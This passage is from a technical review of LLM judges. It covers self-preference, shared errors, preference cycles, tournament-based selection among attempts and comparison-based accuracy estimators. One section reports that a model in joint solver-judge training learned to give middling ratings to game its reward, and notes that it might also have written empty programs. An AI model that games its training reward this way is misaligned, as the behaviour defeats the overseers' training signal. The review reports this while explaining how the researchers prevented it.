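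These figures are compatible because Qwen's solution was usually the right one. If a judge's own solution is right in 96 of 100 right-wrong pairs and the judge always chooses it, its choice is correct 96% of the time, even though it never compares the solutions, and it chooses its own wrong solution in the other four pairs. Qwen's two rates imply that its own solution was right in a similar share of pairs, so the 96.6% is weak evidence that it could tell right solutions from wrong ones. The 86% is the relevant figure for problems the judge failed to solve.

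This still doesn't prove that Qwen favoured its solutions because they were its own. A judge that can't solve a problem may be fooled by anyone's wrong solution. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong solution with another model's while keeping the right solution the same. Self-preference is then measured as how much more the judge favours its own wrong solution than the other model's.

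On reading-comprehension questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a 30% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 36.5%, so it showed no self-preference. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3% and other models' about 28.8%, a difference of 6.5 points. Across all the experiments, which repeated four earlier studies, general difficulty in judging explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the results that had suggested a bias were no longer statistically significant.

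The control doesn't rule out the possibility that the excess comes from judges repeating a mistake instead of favouring a familiar text. Two wrong solutions can reach different answers, and a judge that solves the problem again may arrive at its earlier answer and choose the solution that matches. Either cause would help to explain why judges did worse on their own wrong answers in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

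Familiarity probably plays some part. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that even among the most predictable programs, judges were more lenient towards their own. They were also more lenient towards programs they correctly recognised as theirs.

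*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures self-preference without an answer key by comparing a model's ranking of its own answer with the ranking a panel of other models gives it. Every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than the panel did. A Qwen model did so even though its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Showing judges the names of the models that wrote the answers slightly reduced self-preference, so hiding the names isn't an adequate remedy.

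Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong solutions less often when they reasoned before the verdict, particularly in mathematics. Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that reasoning reduced self-preference once they applied their control. Both findings can be true if reasoning helps a judge reject wrong solutions in general, including its own. The surest way to avoid favouritism is to use a judge that wrote neither solution. A model that judges two of its own solutions can't favour one for being its own, but it can still prefer the one that repeats its usual mistake.

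### Errors that related models share

An outside judge may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the solution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on questions with known answers by marking models' answers against those of another model, the judge. For example, a judge might answer 80% of the questions correctly and a weaker model 50%, all of them among the judge's 80%. If the two models give the same wrong answer to half of the questions the judge gets wrong, the weaker model's measured accuracy is 60%. Judges inflated the scores of weaker models in this way, especially models from the judge's own provider.

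Choosing judges from different companies isn't a complete remedy. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 shared so many errors that together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Across six frontier models, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as between Google's models (0.40).

The errors of a frontier judge and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07, though the small judges made many more errors. Adding five small judges to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90% to 91.5%. The three judges from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves.

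Some of the judges' shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. If 4% of the labels were wrong, and each judge independently misjudged 4% of all pairs, each judge would seem about 92% accurate and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. The three frontier judges had 92% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.56, so a few wrong labels could account for much of the overlap.

Where human ratings are the standard, disagreements about the task can have the same effect. The five best judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, agreed with each other more than with people (kappa 0.46 against 0.28). On the comparisons one judge got wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with a different kind of judging system. It lists shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement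 among the human raters as possible causes, but can't distinguish between them.

Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted labels to measure which judges make the same errors, then giving less weight to those judges' agreement. Trusted labels can also correct an average score for judges' errors, but they can't correct the verdict on a new problem that every judge misunderstands.

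### Cycles

If a judge prefers solution A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences form a cycle and there is no winner. Researchers find cycles by having the judge compare every pair in a group of three solutions.

Every solution in a cycle wins once and loses once. If only A is right, the judge has therefore judged one of A's two comparisons correctly and the other incorrectly. The same is true if only A is wrong. So whenever a cycle includes both right and wrong solutions, the judge is 50% accurate on its right-wrong pairs.

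Noise alone can produce cycles. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge comparing three solutions produces a cycle 25% of the time if they seem equally good to it, 13% if their utilities are spaced 1 apart and 3% if they are spaced 2 apart. For this reason, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests groups of models that range from closely matched to far apart. If a cycle remains after several votes on each pair, the judge is probably using different standards in different comparisons, such as clarity in one and completeness in another.

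Tripathi and colleagues found cycles in 10.8% of cases with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 7.6% with Llama 3 70B. When the judges considered only how well the responses followed instructions, the rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0%. The judges were comparing ordinary chat responses without an answer key, so these rates may not apply to difficult mathematics.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found fewer cycles with a stronger judge. Reasoning before the verdict made comparisons more accurate but produced more cycles. This can happen because a judge that examines each pair closely may weigh different points each time, whereas always choosing the longer solution never produces a cycle.

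Better prompts don't seem to help much. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that earlier researchers tried six prompt templates with limited success, and proposes removing cyclic preferences from the data used to train judges. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes methods that combine probabilities instead of counting wins. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.8 and C beats A with 0.55. Each solution has one win, but their average chances of winning are 0.68 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.38 for C, so A comes first. Averaging always produces a ranking, but if the judge was wrong about A, the ranking will be too.

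### Comparisons or scores?

Tripathi and colleagues argue that comparisons are more easily swayed by superficial cues than pointwise scores are. Confident, wordy or flattering rewrites changed about 35% of preferences in comparisons but only 9% when the judge scored each answer separately. On instructions that a program could check, pointwise accuracy stayed about the same when the worse response became more assertive. When two responses followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but in comparisons they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. A judge that avoids ties has to choose on some other basis, which can be tone or length.

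However, a scoring scale can be too coarse to show a preference. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested judges of recorded speech. One judge gave louder and quieter recordings the same average score, but chose the louder recording 59% of the time in pairwise comparisons. Scores may therefore seem resistant to bias partly because they miss small differences, including real differences in quality.

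Pointwise scoring also has a position bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that judges tend to choose scores at particular positions in the list of options, and that changing the order of the criteria also changes the scores. Using a few random orders reduced the effect for most models. Scores also vary with how strict the judge is in each call, but comparing two solutions in the same call cancels out this variation.

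Scoring solutions separately is better when two may be equally good, because the judge is less likely to report a difference that doesn't exist. When one solution is right and the other wrong, a tie is no help, and comparing them may help the judge find the decisive step. Zhao and colleagues combined the two methods by scoring every solution and comparing only those with nearly equal scores. This limits the number of comparisons, but the pairs compared are those whose differences are hardest for the judge to detect, where position, length and tone have the most influence.

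## Can comparisons find the right solution among many attempts?

If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, at least one of 16 independent attempts will be right about 81% of the time. A perfect judge that picked out the right attempt would therefore raise accuracy on such problems from 10% to about 81% without any change to the model. No judge could do better, because in the remaining cases every attempt is wrong. Selection matters only when a problem has both right and wrong attempts.

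### Knockouts and other tournaments

A knockout tournament is a simple way to turn comparisons into a choice. The judge compares the solutions in pairs, the winners meet in the next round, and the last one left is the judge's choice. If only one of four attempts is right, it has to win twice, so a judge that picks the right solution in 70% of comparisons finds it 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the time. If only one of 16 is right, it has to win four times, and the judge finds it about 24% of the time.

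| Comparison accuracy | One right among 4 | One right among 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 25% | 6% |
| 55% | 30% | 9% |
| 70% | 49% | 24% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% |

A second correct attempt helps a lot. If two of the four are correct, a judge with 70% accuracy ends up with a correct one 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that a knockout tournament's chance of failure can shrink towards zero as attempts and comparisons increase. This requires that the model sometimes solves the problem and that the judge does better than chance on it. A judge that is right 70% of the time over a whole benchmark may be right only 40% of the time on a problem it misunderstands. It would then pick the one right solution out of four 16% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and repeating each comparison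 would lower that rate further.

Other formats give a solution more than one chance. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, compared several formats on 300 chess problems, in which GPT-5.2 had to complete a move legally. Single attempts succeeded 57.3% of the time, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 80.0% of the problems. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged the solutions.

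| Format | Comparisons for 8 solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss (each round pairs solutions with similar records) | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination (a solution is out after two losses) | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| Every pair, most wins | 28 | 75.7% |

The knockout recovered only 56% of the possible gain from 57.3% to 80.0%. Comparing every pair recovered 81%, a difference of 17 problems out of 300, but required four times as many comparisons. Guan and Du nevertheless conclude that the knockout captures most of the available information.

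### How V1 ranks solutions

V1, the method of Singh and colleagues, has the model that wrote the solutions also judge them. For 16 solutions, it compares only 16, 32 or 48 of the 120 possible pairs. It can do this because it chooses the pairs carefully and uses more information from each comparison than which solution the model preferred.

The judge's 1-to-10 ratings of the two solutions, r_i and r_j, decide the winner, and the gap between them determines how much the comparison counts:

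w = max(|r_i − r_j|/9, 0.1).

The largest possible gap is 9, so a 10 against a 1 has a weight of 1, a 6 against a 5 has a weight of 0.11, and a tie has the minimum of 0.1. A solution's score is its weighted win rate,

score = Σ(w × v)/Σw,

where v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Suppose a solution beats one opponent by 9 to 3, loses to another by 6 to 7 and ties with a third. Its ordinary win rate is 50%, but its weighted score is (0.67 + 0.05)/(0.67 + 0.11 + 0.10), or 82%, because the clear win counts most. This helps if wide gaps go with reliable verdicts. If the judge is confidently wrong, the weighting increases the damage.

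V1 makes its comparisons in two phases. It first pairs the solutions at random, then compares each one with a second solution that has a similar score so far, so that none is judged on a single comparison. For 16 solutions this takes at least 16 comparisons, which uses up the smallest budget. With a larger budget, V1 then repeatedly sorts the solutions by score and pairs those with close scores, as in a Swiss tournament, until it has used all its comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing near-equals gives the most information about their order. On 131 programming problems, V1 reached 76.3% accuracy with 48 comparisons, against 72.5% when it paired solutions at random, a difference of five problems.

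### V1 against separate scores

Singh and colleagues tested V1 on programming contests and competition mathematics, using OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They compared it with a pointwise judge that used the same scale. The table shows V1's advantage in percentage points when both methods chose from 16 solutions. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

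| Problems | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, version 5 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The largest gain, 10 points, is the least certain because it amounts to about three problems out of 30. The programming results are based on 165 and 279 problems.

The two methods didn't use equal computation in these results, since V1 could make up to 48 comparisons while the pointwise judge gave 16 scores. In a fairer test, each method had 64 model calls. V1 used them for 16 solutions and 48 comparisons, and the pointwise method used them for 32 solutions and 32 scores. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, V1 averaged 45% on the programming problems and the pointwise method about 33%. V1 still read more text, because each comparison contains two solutions. Another fair test would have been to score the same 16 solutions three times each, since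 averaging the scores might have broken some ties. On one problem, where four of the 16 programs were correct, the pointwise judge gave 12 programs the maximum score and selected one that was too slow. V1 selected a faster, correct program.

The advantage over pointwise scoring also held when the researchers counted only problems with both right and wrong attempts. V1 helped most on hard problems, where it raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 40.2% for a single attempt to 63.9%. The gain was 15.4 points on medium problems, and on easy ones the model was already right 99.3% of the time. But a model that succeeds on 40% of its attempts produces about six right solutions in 16 attempts, so the result is little evidence of how well V1 works on problems the model almost always fails.

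SWE-bench Lite is closer to ordinary work, with 300 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from public software projects. A solution is a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each issue, then judged them using only the issue and the patches, without the rest of the code or any test results. Taking the first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues, pointwise scoring resolved 28.3%, and V1 resolved 33.3%.

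One of these issues concerned an error message that gave the wrong format for a length of time. The patch with the best pointwise score added help text but left the message unchanged, while V1 chose a patch that corrected it. On another issue, V1 preferred an elaborate patch that changed two files and broke something else to a simpler, correct one. Singh and colleagues suggest that a complicated patch can look more thorough beside a simple one, much as a long solution can beside a short one.

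Instead of choosing a solution, a model can merge several into a new one. Singh and colleagues found that repeated merging often discards right solutions, so fewer problems have at least one right solution in the pool after each round. Selection avoids this because it leaves the pool intact. On LiveCodeBench, V1 reached higher accuracy with 48 comparisons than merging did at its best. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, combining V1 with merging reached 93.3%.

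### Training the solver and the judge together

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write and compare solutions at the same time. For each of 24,000 programming problems, the model wrote four solutions, and a program ran them against tests. The model received a reward of 1 for each solution that passed every test and 0 for any other. It then rated its own solutions in pairs. The researchers rescaled each rating to a value v between 0 and 1 and compared it with y, which is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. The model received a reward of 1 − |v − y| for a rating within 0.2 of y, and 0 for any other.

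Two details of this scheme prevent the model from earning rewards without learning to judge. Without the 0.2 limit, it learned to rate every solution near the middle of the scale, where a rating is never very wrong. If it could also earn rewards for comparing two wrong solutions, it might start to write empty programs, which are easy to reject. The researchers therefore left out of training all pairs in which both solutions were wrong.

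The trained model reached 53.9% on LiveCodeBench version 5 with 32 comparisons, compared with 47.4% for a model trained the same way to give pointwise scores. Its single attempts were also 2.7 to 8.7 points more accurate than those of a model trained only to write solutions, even though that model wrote twice as many solutions per problem during training.

This training needs answers that a program can check, because the tests supply every y. It could still be useful on problems without an answer key if the skill carries over to them, but these experiments don't show whether it does, because all the programming benchmarks had tests.

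### Comparing one aspect at a time

Guan and Du's method, published in November 2026, uses five prompts that give the judge different criteria for comparing solutions. Eight solutions enter a knockout tournament, and a majority vote across the five prompts decides each match. On competition mathematics, for example, one prompt has the judge pick the solution with fewer mistakes, and another has it pick the one that handles edge cases better. The judge sees each pair of solutions in both orders under every prompt. If its verdict changes with the order, that prompt's vote is chosen at random.

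The next table compares this with three alternatives that also choose from eight solutions. The general judge is prompted only to pick the better solution, and the majority of five tries decides each match. In the next column, the judging model uses each of the five aspect prompts to approve or reject each solution on its own, and the solution with the most approvals wins. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions, and GPT-5-mini judged GPT-5.2's. HLE is a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test.

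| Solver and problems | Commonest answer | General comparisons | Aspects, judged separately | Aspects, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | 96.7% | 95.3% | 96.7% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | 50.5% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HLE | 48.0% | 43.3% | 46.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, chess moves | 99.0% | 96.7% | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.2, AIME | 66.0% | 69.3% | 78.0% | 82.7% |
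| GPT-5.2, HMMT | 26.9% | 31.2% | 36.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5.2, HLE | 12.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.2, chess moves | 52.7% | 61.7% | 62.0% | 70.0% |

Comparing solutions by aspect beat choosing the most common answer in seven of the eight rows, but general comparisons did so in only three. Asking which solution is better therefore doesn't always improve on counting answers.

The table also complicates V1's case for comparisons. In every row, approving solutions separately on five aspects beat general comparisons, and it used 40 model calls per problem instead of 70. What the judge looks for seems to matter at least as much as whether it sees one solution or two. V1's pointwise baseline asked a single general question, so the lead V1 reports for comparisons might shrink against a pointwise judge with better prompts. Still, when both methods used the same aspects, comparing solutions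 beat judging them separately by 1 to 8 points in every row.

Some of these differences are small. GPT-5.2's accuracy on HMMT ranged from 36.6% to 40.9% across random knockout brackets, and that 4.3-point range is wider than the method's 3.2-point lead over separate approval there. Comparing by aspect can also use about four times as much input text as separate approval, and each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

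The method worked when one model both wrote and judged the solutions. Choosing the most common answer gave GPT-5-mini 53.3% on AIME and 25.8% on HMMT, and the method raised these scores to 64.7% and 35.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only two points on AIME and one problem out of 93 on HMMT.

### Earlier methods

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used comparisons to choose among partial solutions. GPT-3.5 proposed several next steps, a series of comparisons between random pairs narrowed them to the few most promising, and the model then extended those. Rejected steps stayed in the pool and could win a later comparison, so one wrong judgement did not permanently rule out a promising step. Majority voting can't guide this kind of search because an unfinished solution has no final answer to count.

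The table compares this with an earlier search that scored each step separately. AQuA contains 254 arithmetic word problems, the Game of 24 involves making 24 from four numbers, and the Sudoku puzzles have five rows and five columns.

| Search method | AQuA | Game of 24 | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 57.1% | 34.3% | 46.7% |
| Comparisons instead of scores | 59.0% | 36.3% | 50.0% |
| Scores, rejected steps kept | 58.0% | 39.0% | 56.7% |
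| Comparisons, rejected steps kept | 61.4% | 40.0% | 60.0% |

Replacing scores with comparisons added 2 to 3 points. Keeping the rejected steps helped more on two of the three tasks, so comparisons account for only part of the improvement. The Sudoku results come from just ten puzzles, each tried three times.

*Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) used a knockout to find sound reasoning among solutions that all reach the right answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, answered yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and 59% of its solutions had the right answer. GPT-4, which was given the relevant facts, judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those. Guessing is right half the time on such questions, so the share with valid reasoning would probably be higher for problems with a numerical answer.

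Their method, REPS, takes eight solutions with the right answer and has the model that wrote them compare their reasoning in a knockout, with five votes per match. The winners become the examples of good solutions for training a verifier. To test the verifier, the researchers gave it sets of five solutions, of which one was valid, two reached the right answer by faulty reasoning and two were wrong. On the yes-or-no questions, it chose the valid one 39.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for a verifier trained on any solution with the right answer and 20% for guessing. On school science questions, the REPS verifier chose the valid one 53.1% of the time and the other verifier 38.9%.

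The verifier's accuracy in choosing final answers hardly improved, from 67.1% to 67.3% on the yes-or-no questions and from 52.4% to 54.8% on the science questions. REPS therefore helps mainly when the argument matters as well as the answer. It also needs an answer key to find the solutions that enter the knockout.

More comparisons made REPS worse. As Kawabata and Sugawara increased the number of solutions from 4 to 64 and the votes per match from 3 to 20, the verifier chose valid reasoning less often, and the winning solutions grew longer. The judge preferred longer solutions, and the extra matches and votes increased the effect of that preference on the result. A larger tournament finds the solution that the judge most prefers, which is the best solution only if the judge's preferences match the quality of the solutions.

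### Majority voting as a rival

Majority voting means choosing the most common final answer. It needs no judge, but it works only where answers can match exactly, which excludes most programs and proofs. Where it works, it is hard to beat, because correct attempts agree while wrong ones often give different answers.

Majority voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With more attempts, the accuracy of voting falls from 30% towards zero. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured how often this happens to two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for a Qwen model and 66% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the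 other problems were larger.

A judge could improve on majority voting by choosing right answers that were outvoted, but it loses accuracy whenever it overturns a right majority. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), three open models answered 150 competition questions 16 times each. The majority was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one attempt was right in 87.7%, so perfect selection could add only 9.3 points. A judge that overturned 5% of the right majorities would lose 3.9 points and need to choose 42% of the outvoted right answers to break even.

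An ordinary judge can miss the right solution when most attempts are wrong. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports results separately for cases where the majority was right and cases where only a minority was. On the school-level problems of GSM8K, a judge chose the right answer in 89.6% of the majority-right cases but only 6.7% of the minority-right cases. On harder competition problems, the figures were 83.3% and 72.7%. The paper's own method, which examines the points where the solutions diverge, achieved 97.3% and 65.4% on GSM8K.

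Combining votes with a judge's opinion is often better than relying on either alone. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on right and wrong solutions to score each solution. To combine the scores with the votes, they averaged the scores of the solutions that shared an answer and subtracted a penalty if few solutions did. Each method chose from 32 attempts by a model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1.

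| Method | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Highest score | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Commonest answer | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Scores and votes combined | 69.1% | 65.6% |

On AIME, choosing the highest-scoring solution did worse than voting, because a set of 32 solutions often includes a wrong one that the scorer rates very highly. The penalty guards against this because few other solutions usually reach the same wrong answer. Scoring added only 2% to the compute used to write the solutions. A judge that wrote out its reasoning for each solution would have added more than 150%, enough to generate many more attempts instead.

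A stronger solver may be a better use of resources than any of these methods. Ma and Zhang let a more accurate model overrule a weaker model's majority answer when enough of the stronger model's eight answers agreed. This improved on the weakest model's majority answer at some settings, but taking the stronger model's most common answer was better still.

### How much of the possible gain a judge recovers

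Guan and Du separated the problems on which all 16 attempts were wrong from those on which a correct attempt was available but not chosen. The last column below shows the share of solvable problems (those with at least one correct attempt) on which comparison by aspect chose a correct one.

| Solver and problems | No right attempt | Right attempt lost | Solvable problems answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
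| GPT-5.2, HMMT | 57.0% | 1.1% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | 34.4% | 6.5% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2, chess moves | 19.0% | 8.7% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HLE | 34.3% | 13.7% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2, HLE | 72.0% | 12.7% | 55% |

In every row, problems with no right attempt outnumber problems where a right attempt lost, so better solutions would help more than better judging. The last column overstates the judge's skill, because it includes problems on which nearly every attempt was right. Even so, GPT-5.2's 97% on HMMT is surprisingly high. The judge chose correctly in 82.9% of right-wrong pairs there, and at that rate a single right attempt would survive four rounds only 47% of the time. Most of the solvable problems must have had several right attempts, or else the judge did better than its average in the comparisons that decided the result.

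A judge's accuracy also depends on the share of attempts that are right. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash rank its own solutions to more than 15,000 questions, with the final answers hidden. On the questions with the smallest share of right attempts, it ranked a right solution above a wrong one less than half the time. Its accuracy rose with that share, and was halfway between chance and its highest level when about 15% of the attempts were right. On the open-answer questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it didn't reach the halfway point until 37% were right.

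The pattern remained when every list contained two right and six wrong solutions, so it doesn't come from easier questions having more right solutions in their lists. When the model rarely answers a question correctly, its wrong solutions seem to be harder to tell from right ones. A knockout makes this problem worse, because the only right attempt among 16 has to win four comparisons in a row on the kind of question where the judge is least reliable.

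On average, judging still improved accuracy. Ji and colleagues reached about 70.9% by combining the judge's rankings with how often each answer appeared, compared with 63.8% for majority voting. Most of the gain came from problems where a wrong answer appeared more often than the right one.

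## Can a model's comparisons sharpen the measurement of its own accuracy?

Comparisons can help measure a model's accuracy even if they are often wrong, as long as they correlate with the model's successes and failures. Dong and colleagues use comparisons this way on benchmarks with so few questions that luck strongly affects the score.

### How uncertain a small benchmark is

Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 50% answers 30 questions, the number in AIME 2025. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true accuracy, is

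√(0.5 × 0.5/30) = 0.091,

or about 9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval around a score of 50% runs from 32% to 68%. Bringing the standard error down to 3 points would take about 280 questions. On small benchmarks the usual formula can itself mislead, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. If a model answers 15 out of 15 questions correctly, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

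A score depends partly on chance, because the questions may be easier or harder than usual and the model may be lucky or unlucky on each of them. Suppose a model solves half of all questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its accuracy is 50%, and the variance of a single result is 0.25. Differences between questions account for 0.16 of this and luck on individual answers for 0.09. Asking each question many times would remove the luck, but the standard error on 30 questions would still be √(0.16/30), or 7.3 points. Changing the questions can change a score by a large amount. Dong and colleagues give the example of a benchmark with new problems every month, on which Qwen3.5-397B scored 23.1% in December 2025 and 47.8% in January 2026.

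Some differences between published accuracies have little to do with chance. Three published accuracies for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, are 65.2%, 55.7% and 40.2%, and Dong and colleagues measured 59.1%. The standard error with that many questions is about 3.5 points, so most of the 25-point gap between the highest and lowest figures must come from differences in prompts, settings or scoring, which a more precise estimator can't remove.

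### Control variates

A *control variate* is a quantity that varies with what we want to measure and whose average we already know. Suppose a kiosk sells 200 ice creams on a sunny day and 100 on a rainy one, and half of all days are sunny. Someone who doesn't know the average sales records ten days, seven of them sunny, and gets an average of 170. The sample had 20 percentage points too many sunny days, and a sunny day brings 100 more sales than a rainy one, so the estimate should come down by 0.2 × 100, to the true average of 150.

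In general, if A is the quantity of interest and C is the control variate, the corrected value is

A − b(C − average of C).

The term in brackets is zero on average, so the correction doesn't bias the estimate, whatever the value of b. The variance is smallest when b is the covariance of A and C divided by the variance of C. It is then 1 − ρ² times its original size, where ρ is the correlation between A and C. The correction doesn't help if A and C are uncorrelated, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a quarter, as much as collecting a third more data would.

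### From a comparison to a correction

Dong and colleagues' estimator turns comparisons into a control variate for each question:

1. The tested model answers the question, and a program checks the answer against the key. The result a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
2. Other models write two solutions. In one set-up GPT-5 mini wrote both, and in the other it wrote one and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the other.
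3. The tested model compares the two solutions. Together, the solutions and the verdict are called z.
4. Gemini 3 Flash reads the problem x and the comparison z, then predicts the probability t(x, z) that the tested model answers the problem correctly.
5. The researchers repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten new pairs of solutions and average the ten predictions to get m(x).

The estimated accuracy is the average over all questions of

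a + m(x) − t(x, z).

Suppose the average prediction for a question is 0.7, but Gemini predicts 0.8 based on the first comparison. If that comparison is a sign that the model was lucky on this question, the 0.1 difference should be subtracted from the model's score. A correct answer then counts as 0.9 instead of 1, and a wrong one as −0.1 instead of 0.

The first comparison and the ten others come from the same process, so t and m have the same average and the correction is zero on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if Gemini predicts badly, but bad predictions can make it less precise.

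Dong and colleagues prove that no other regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples, under three conditions. The score must have a finite variance, as right-or-wrong results always do. The number of repeated comparisons must grow with the number of questions. And t must approach the true probability of a correct answer, given the problem and the comparison.

It is doubtful that the third condition holds in the experiments. The researchers first tried to train a small neural network to make the predictions, but they had too few questions for such long texts, so they used Gemini instead. Gemini isn't trained on the questions, so its predictions don't improve as the number of questions grows. The prompt also doesn't identify the model being tested. GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B therefore get the same prediction when they prefer the same solution, apart from randomness in Gemini's replies,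 although their accuracies on GPQA Diamond are 86% and 47%.

Some comparisons may also be weak evidence of correctness. To save computation, the researchers capped the length of the auxiliary solutions, and they accept that some may end before reaching an answer. They argue that the early reasoning contains enough information.

### What a comparison has to reveal

With a perfect predictor, the variance of a single result has three parts: differences between questions, luck that the comparison reveals, and luck that it doesn't. The estimator removes only the second part. In the earlier example, luck accounts for 0.09 of the 0.25 variance, so even a comparison that revealed all of it would reduce the standard error on 30 questions only from 9.1 to 7.3 points.

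The gain therefore depends on whether the comparison provides information about this particular answer beyond what the problem already provides. Dong and colleagues argue that it naturally does, because the tested model helps to produce both the answer and the comparison. But if these come from separate calls to a fixed model, they are independent given the problem.

Loaded dice show why. If a die is known to land on six half the time, one roll doesn't help predict the next, even though both come from the same die. If the die is instead drawn from a box of dice with different loadings, a six on the first roll makes a six on the second more likely, because it suggests that the die is heavily loaded towards six. Here, the problem corresponds to the die. A model tends to give both right answers and right verdicts on easy problems, so the two may be strongly correlated across a benchmark. But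 m(x) is the average prediction for the same problem, so subtracting it removes this correlation.

If the calls are independent, the true probability of a correct answer doesn't depend on the verdict. A perfect predictor would therefore always make t equal to m, and the estimate would be the ordinary score. An imperfect predictor makes the estimate less precise. Suppose Gemini's predictions for the same question vary between comparisons with a standard deviation of 0.2. With ten repetitions, this adds 0.04 × 1.1, or 0.044, to the variance of each result. On 30 questions, the standard error rises from 9.1 to 9.9 percentage points.

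This is true however well the model compares solutions. A model that always picked the right solution would give the same verdict on a pair whether or not its own answer happened to be correct. Dong and colleagues describe their condition as a nonzero generation-verification gap, but the gap is neither necessary nor sufficient for the comparisons to help. A model that prefers whichever solution matches the answer it has just given is a poor judge of problems it fails, but its verdict shows which answer it gave, which is what this estimator needs.

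The independence argument therefore depends on how the researchers collected the answers and verdicts. They first obtained the tested model's answer, then asked for the comparison in a prompt that contains the problem and the two solutions but not the model's own answer. These appear to be two separate calls, although the paper doesn't say so outright. If both requests were part of one conversation, the model could have seen its earlier answer and the argument wouldn't apply. The paper doesn't report how often the verdicts were right, either overall or on problems the model failed, so it doesn't test its opening claim that models can reliably compare solutions to problems they can't solve.

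Sampling more answers is a simpler way to reduce the luck. For each question, the method uses one answer and 11 comparisons from the tested model, besides the other models' solutions and Gemini's predictions. If the tested model answered each question 12 times instead, the variance due to luck in the example would fall from 0.09 to 0.0075, and the standard error from 9.1 to 7.5 points. This is nearly as good as the best that comparisons could achieve. It works without any link between answers and verdicts, and it needs no new labels because the same key marks all 12 answers.

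### A simulation with the link built in

Dong and colleagues' simulation supports the method, but it assumes a link between the tested model's answer and its verdict that is missing when the two come from separate calls. In the simulation, the correct answer is a number x, and the tested model answers x + e, where e is its error. The two auxiliary solutions, which represent other models' work, are x + 0.8e and x + 0.6e, each with added noise, so they contain most of the tested model's own error on the same question. The simulated verdict favours whichever solution is closer to the tested model's answer.

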